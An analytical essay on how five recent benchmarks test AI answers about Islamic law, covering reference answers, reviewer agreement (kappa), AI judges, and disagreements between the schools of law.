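Without a list of the people Anthropic consulted, some critics have relied on anecdotes. Hale writes that one AI company's contact for Catholics did not know what an encyclical was and called the pope Leo XII. He names neither the man nor the company, so the story may not concern Anthropic even if it is true. A list would let readers judge Anthropic by the people it consulted. But it would not show a Muslim woman who asks Claude about her divorce whether the answer follows her school of law, because Anthropic says it asked its guests how character forms.

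## Who checks AI answers on religious law and ethics

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants Muslim scholars to vet AI output on religious matters, and that Nahdlatul Ulama in Indonesia forbids chatbots from issuing fatwas. A Saudi "fatwa robot" gives out only fatwas that scholars have already verified and passes other questions to a live scholar. Nobody can vet millions of private conversations this way, so researchers put sample questions to the models and score the replies, as five recent papers do for Islam.

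### How researchers score an answer

The researchers write a question and a reference answer, which they treat as correct. A judge then compares the model's reply with the reference answer. If the question is multiple-choice, the judge can be a short program that checks the letter. If the model answers in sentences, the judge is a person or, far more often, another AI model that follows written marking instructions, called a rubric.

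One of Elmahjub and colleagues' questions was about *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. The question stated that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, required the contract to specify eight things, and asked the model to list them. According to the reference answer, he required six. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick listed eight, and the judge, OpenAI's o3, gave it no marks. The judge could mark the answer without any knowledge of Islamic law because the reference answer contained the number. If that number had been wrong, o3 would have penalised a model that gave the right one.

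Researchers can test a judge by having a second judge mark the same replies. Two judges who accept nearly everything will nearly always agree, so counting how often they agree is not enough. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond what chance would produce by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

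### An invented example: 100 answers about savings accounts

Suppose a mufti and an academic historian of Islamic law each judge whether the same 100 AI answers about savings accounts are acceptable. The mufti accepts 70, the academic accepts 60, and both accept 45. That leaves 25 that only the mufti accepts, 15 that only the academic accepts, and 15 that both reject. They agree on 60 per cent of the answers: the 45 they both accept and the 15 they both reject.

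That level of agreement is less impressive when compared with chance. If each had marked at random while accepting the same share of answers, they would have agreed on 54 per cent, both accepting 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6) and both rejecting 12 per cent (0.3 × 0.4).

kappa = (0.60 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.13

Such a low figure could mean that one of them is incompetent, or that they were judging different things. For example, the mufti accepts the answer "Avoid accounts with a fixed return, because Islam forbids interest," since a Muslim who follows it will do nothing forbidden. The academic rejects it because it leaves out the ruling by al-Azhar's institute that permits such accounts. The academic accepts the answer "Most jurists forbid a fixed return, but al-Azhar's institute permits it" as an accurate detached statement that takes neither side. The mufti rejects it because he expects savers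 to read it as permission to pick the easier ruling.

If most of the 40 disagreements are like these, the mufti was judging whether an answer is safe to follow and the academic whether it is an accurate description, so both may be right. The researchers could test this by asking both reviewers to mark every answer separately for accuracy and safety, then calculating kappa for each. If the reviewers agreed on accuracy but not on safety, they would be disagreeing about a norm. If they still disagreed on accuracy, one of them might have a fact wrong, and they might be able to settle it by checking a book. None of the five papers compares muftis' marks with academics' marks on the same answers.

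### Where the reference answers come from

Elmahjub and colleagues took their reference answers from law books. An associate professor who specialises in Islamic law read 38 works, the oldest from the eighth century, and drew 271 questions and answers from them. The team, supervised by the same professor, turned these into 718 test questions, which range from naming a book's author to applying a rule to a new case. The paper says that nobody needed to measure agreement at the reading stage, because the answers came directly from authoritative sources. This puts too much trust in a single reader, who can overlook an exception on the next page. The books represent seven schools of law. In a comparison with other tests, the paper counts three of these as Shi'i, an error that a second specialist might have caught, since one of the three, the Zahiri school of Ibn Hazm, is Sunni.

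*A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces IslamicTurathBench, a test that is also based on books. Its 35 sources cover seven fields, including law, theology and Sufism. A researcher with a master's degree chose the passages, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draft questions about them, and edited or discarded the drafts. Three professors then reviewed the results. The paper calls the questions "expert-written", which overstates the experts' role because Gemini wrote the first drafts. After a trial run, the team re-examined 462 questions that looked suspicious and corrected 112. The corrections included revising 78 reference answers and changing the correct letter on 12 multiple-choice questions.

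AI models did most of the writing for the law questions in *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026). Three OpenAI models extracted rulings from a single book, 'Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*, which al-Azhar had commissioned. Another model checked the rulings against the text, and GPT-5.1 turned them into multiple-choice questions. Abdelaal and colleagues criticise an earlier test as circular because it took its answers from one AI model. Their own method is less circular because it starts from a book, but the only human check was by a professor of comparative jurisprudence at al-Azhar, who reviewed 213 of the 4,000 law questions. He rejected three, two of them for attributing a ruling to the wrong school. If his sample was typical, about 56 of all the law questions would deserve rejection.

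The rest of IslamicMMLU covers the Qur'an and the reports about the Prophet. In one set of questions, a model must classify a report as authentic, good, weak or fabricated. The researchers used lines from Arabic poems as the fabricated reports, which a model could recognise as poetry without knowing anything about forged reports.

*SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses real fatwas (jurists' rulings) on money matters, collected from 13 official websites in seven Arab countries. It also includes questions on the standards that Islamic banks follow and on ordinary accounting. Gemini 2.5 Pro shortened the fatwas by cutting greetings, reference numbers and the closing formula "God knows best". It kept a scholar's name only where the question asked for that scholar's opinion. This made the questions tidier, but "God knows best" is a mufti's admission that he may be wrong, and his name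 tells the reader whose opinion it is.

For *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) had three systems write an essay on each of 50 titles taken from blog posts by Islamic scholars. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4o, the Qatari model Fanar, and Ansari AI, a chatbot for Muslims that looks up the Qur'an and reports about the Prophet. An AI judge then searched for the verses and reports that the essays cited and scored each essay. The researchers used no reference answers, though the scholars' own posts would have made a useful comparison.

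### Who the reviewers were and how far they agreed

| Test | Size | Human reviewers | Measured agreement | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmahjub and colleagues | 718 questions | An associate professor of law; two Islamic law experts, who marked 140 replies | Kappa 0.73 on correctness, 0.72 on invented content | GPT-5, 68% |
| Gaben and colleagues | 3,465 questions | Three professors and a researcher in Islamic studies | Alpha 0.81 when correcting questions | Gemini 3 Pro, 0.89 out of 1 |
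| Abdelaal and colleagues | 10,013 questions | One al-Azhar professor, for 213 law questions | None, with one reviewer | Gemini 3 Flash, 94% |
| Elbadry and colleagues | 14,380 items | Islamic finance experts for the banking standards; native Arabic speakers for the fatwas | Kappa 0.89 on multiple-choice fatwa questions, 0.84 when checking the AI judge | Claude Opus 4.5, 92% on multiple-choice fatwa questions |
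| Mushtaq and colleagues | 150 essays | One person, training not stated | None | GPT-4o, 3.9 out of 5 |

Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that also handles graded scores. The percentages in the last column come from different questions, so they do not show that one model is better than another.

These agreement figures are far higher than the 0.13 in the invented example, but they don't show that the reference answers or the fatwas are sound. Elmahjub and colleagues gave their two experts the reference answers and a labelling manual. The experts' similar marks show that they applied the manual in much the same way, which they could have done even if a reference answer was wrong. The 0.89 in SAHM comes from two native Arabic speakers who checked whether each multiple-choice question matched the fatwa behind it. Any careful reader of Arabic can do that, but recognising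 that a fatwa is eccentric takes a jurist.

Elmahjub and colleagues also misdescribe a kappa of 0.816 among the two experts and the AI judge as 81.6 per cent agreement. The two scales are different, and 60 per cent agreement can correspond to a kappa of only 0.13. They therefore understate their result, because the raw percentage is always higher than kappa unless agreement is perfect.

Most of the reviewers whose jobs are listed in the papers work at universities. The professor at al-Azhar may well also have trained as a jurist. But none of the reviewers was asked whether a believer could safely act on an answer.

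### Behind the best scores

GPT-5's 68 per cent is an unweighted average of its scores on thirteen kinds of question, though one kind has 267 questions and another has five. Each answer to one of those five moves the overall score by about 1.5 points, and GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only two points. The 267 questions ask whether a named book discusses some concept. The weakest model tested, a small one from Meta, got 98 per cent of them right after seeing a few examples, though it could name a book's school only 27 per cent of the time. One would expect that pattern if the right answer were nearly always yes.

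GPT-5 was right 78 per cent of the time when asked to explain the reason for a rule, but only 47 per cent when asked to list the conditions of a contract. Someone who wants to know whether a sale is valid needs the conditions, and a fluent explanation of the rule's purpose will make a wrong list more believable. The models rarely declined to answer, and even the best of them did so on fewer than 4 per cent of questions. How often they accepted a false statement in the question, such as one that assigned a Hanafi book to the Maliki school, varied greatly, from 8 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 86 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

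Elbadry and colleagues found a similar problem with length. The muftis' edited answers in their collection were typically about 50 words long and the models' about 300, with no matching gain in accuracy. One answer from Google's Gemma 3 27B called a permissible transaction forbidden and cited a misquoted report about the Prophet as support. In a sample of 500 wrong answers from all parts of the test, 11 per cent of the errors involved fabricated evidence.

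Gaben and colleagues had three professors of Islamic studies answer 148 of the questions without looking anything up. The professors scored 0.75 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90. Gaben and colleagues do not say whether these were the three professors who had reviewed the questions. If they were, they scored lower despite having an advantage. Most of the gap comes from questions about a supplied passage, on which the professors scored 0.63 and the model 0.93. On open questions with no passage, the professors scored 0.75 and the model 0.77. On the passage questions, the professors may have written short answers that left out details listed in the reference answers, since they seem unlikely to have misunderstood a third of what they read.

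### Questions on which the schools differ

Muslim jurists disagree about whether a man must join others for the five daily prayers. In an example from IslamicMMLU, the Shafi'i school treats group prayer as a duty of the community, the Hanbali school as a duty of each individual, and the Maliki school as recommended. A test that accepted only one of these as "the Islamic ruling" would mark a model wrong for giving another school's position.

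The usual solution is to name the school. Elmahjub and colleagues give the model the book, its author and its school along with the question. Gaben and colleagues say they name a source, author or school whenever necessary, and one of their questions asks about "the stronger view in the Shafi'i school". They also accept several answers to each of 32 questions. But all their law books appear to be Shafi'i, and a sample question for beginners, on when a fasting person must break the fast, mentions no school. If the schools differ on any part of the answer, a Hanafi answer would lose marks.

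Naming the school makes marking fair but removes the hardest part of the task. People who consult a chatbot often do not mention their school, and some will not know it. A good answer would tell them that the schools disagree, or ask which one they follow. Elmahjub and colleagues include only five questions on comparing schools, and the sample question they print contrasts Abu Hanifa with Abu Yusuf, his pupil in the same school.

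Abdelaal and colleagues also asked 800 questions that named no school and offered four options, each the correct ruling of one Sunni school. Instead of marking the answers, they counted how often each model chose each school. An even split would give each school 200. Gemini 3 Flash came close to that, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6 per cent of the time. The researchers report that, after correcting for having tested 26 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a preference too strong to be chance. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's result, since 35.6 per cent of 800 is about 285, which is too far above 200 to be chance unless GPT-5.1 left many questions unanswered. The format also required models to pick a letter, so they could not give the best reply, which is that the schools differ.

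Elbadry and colleagues say that their test only checks whether answers are faithful to the source and does not judge between schools. But the standard instruction is to choose the correct answer "according to Shari'ah rulings", without the name of a school or the website the fatwa came from. *Riba* is one of the largest categories in the collection. A question about a fixed return on savings could have opposite correct answers depending on whether the fatwa came from a council that follows the International Islamic Fiqh Academy or one that follows al-Azhar's institute, and the model would have no way to determine which. Mushtaq and colleagues leave the differences between schools to future work, though Islamic law is one of the five subjects of their essays.

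Anyone who tests answers about another religion has to be just as specific. A reference answer on contraception should state whether it gives the teaching of the Catholic magisterium or the views of Catholic theologians. If it gives the magisterium's teaching, it should also state that teaching's grade of authority. A reference answer on donating a heart after brain death should name the posek whose ruling it follows. Naming the version of the Vinaya is not enough for an answer on the ordination of Buddhist nuns, because Anālayo and Ṭhānissaro read the same version differently. Anyone writing a test on Hinduism would have to decide whose texts and whose practice count, which Batra and Doniger never agreed on.

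### What a mufti and an academic are likely to miss

A mufti who has spent his life in one school may accept an answer that says "Islam requires" when it should say "the Hanafi school requires". He may also accept inaccurate history if it doesn't affect the ruling. For example, a mufti who was taught that the gate of ijtihad had closed would have no reason to mark that claim wrong. A mufti may also reject an accurate answer because he dislikes how people will use it.

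An academic is more likely than a mufti to pass an answer that is true but risky to act on. For example, an answer might correctly say that some early jurists let women lead men in prayer. An academic would accept this as it stands, but a mufti would want it to add that the established schools do not allow this at the Friday prayer. Without that warning, a reader could arrange a Friday prayer led by a woman and learn afterwards that most of her congregation thought it invalid.

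The academic may also overlook what the chatbot failed to ask. Elmahjub and colleagues cite the medieval jurist Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya, who argued that the same legal principle can lead to different results in different circumstances. If a woman asked about her divorce, a mufti would first want to know exactly what her husband had said, and how often. A historian of divorce law might not notice that the chatbot never asked. Elmahjub and colleagues allow only one reply to each question, so a model would gain nothing by replying with a sensible question of its own.

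Muftis and historians would both miss some mistakes. Neither is trained to spot, for example, a misleading account of how banks use deposits, which was El-Gamal's complaint about the al-Azhar ruling of 2002. It therefore makes sense that SAHM uses finance experts.

### AI judges and other people's rubrics

In every test except IslamicMMLU, which is entirely multiple-choice, an AI model marks at least some of the replies. It applies a rubric, written by someone else, that defines a good answer in advance. Mushtaq and colleagues adapted theirs partly from earlier work on marking essays, and one of its six criteria is originality. Writing teachers value originality, but a mufti might think it has no place in an answer about prayer, and an academic checking whether the essay described the tradition correctly would not care whether it was original.

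The rubric in IslamicLegalBench counts any reply that gets no marks as a "hallucination", meaning that the model made something up. If a model gives the Maliki rule when asked for the Hanafi one, the reply is wrong, but a real jurist did hold that view. A mufti would want to know which kind of error it was, since a Muslim who follows the Maliki rule by accident is in a better position than one who follows a rule nobody ever taught.

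AI judges often agree closely with each other. The two in IslamicTurathBench reached an alpha of 0.94 on their marks for replies, though in nearly a fifth of cases their marks differed enough that a third model had to decide. But models trained on much the same text and given the same instructions can make the same mistakes. In that test, one Google model also drafted the questions, another was one of the two judges, another settled their disagreements, and another, Gemini 3 Pro, came first. Bias in the judges' marking cannot fully explain that result, because Gemini 3 Pro also led on the multiple-choice questions, which a program marked. It may still have benefited from another Google model drafting the questions.

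Elbadry and colleagues checked their AI judge more carefully. Two expert Arabic annotators scored 200 replies by the same rubric, and the judge's scores correlated closely with theirs (0.92). The team also rescored everything with GPT-4o in case their judge, a Gemini model, was favouring Gemini models. Gemini 3 Flash's scores rose, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since GPT-4o may simply mark more leniently. The comparison with the annotators is better evidence, though it shows only that the judge applies the rubric as those two people did.

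Mushtaq and colleagues used two AI judges with the same search tools, and the judges reached opposite results on accuracy. The first scored each essay separately and gave GPT-4o a higher average for Islamic accuracy than Ansari AI, 3.93 against 3.68. The second compared the essays side by side and chose Ansari AI's as the most accurate on 42 of the 50 topics. They suggest that comparing the two judges offers early evidence that the method is valid, but the conflicting results on accuracy, which matters most to a Muslim reader, are closer to evidence against it. The one human reviewer found nothing to change. A jurist could have determined which judge was right by reading ten of the disputed essays.

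An AI judge would not resolve the disagreement in the invented example either. If its rubric gives a mark for mentioning that jurists disagree, its score will agree with the academic's. If the rubric deducts a mark for anything in the answer that is not in the reference fatwa, its score will agree with the mufti's. In either case, two AI judges might agree almost perfectly with each other, and readers could not tell from the published score that the rubric favored one reviewer. Instead, the mufti and the academic could each write a rubric, and the researchers could have the AI judge apply both and publish two scores. A saver in Cairo and a student writing an essay on Islamic banking could then each use the score that fits their purpose.
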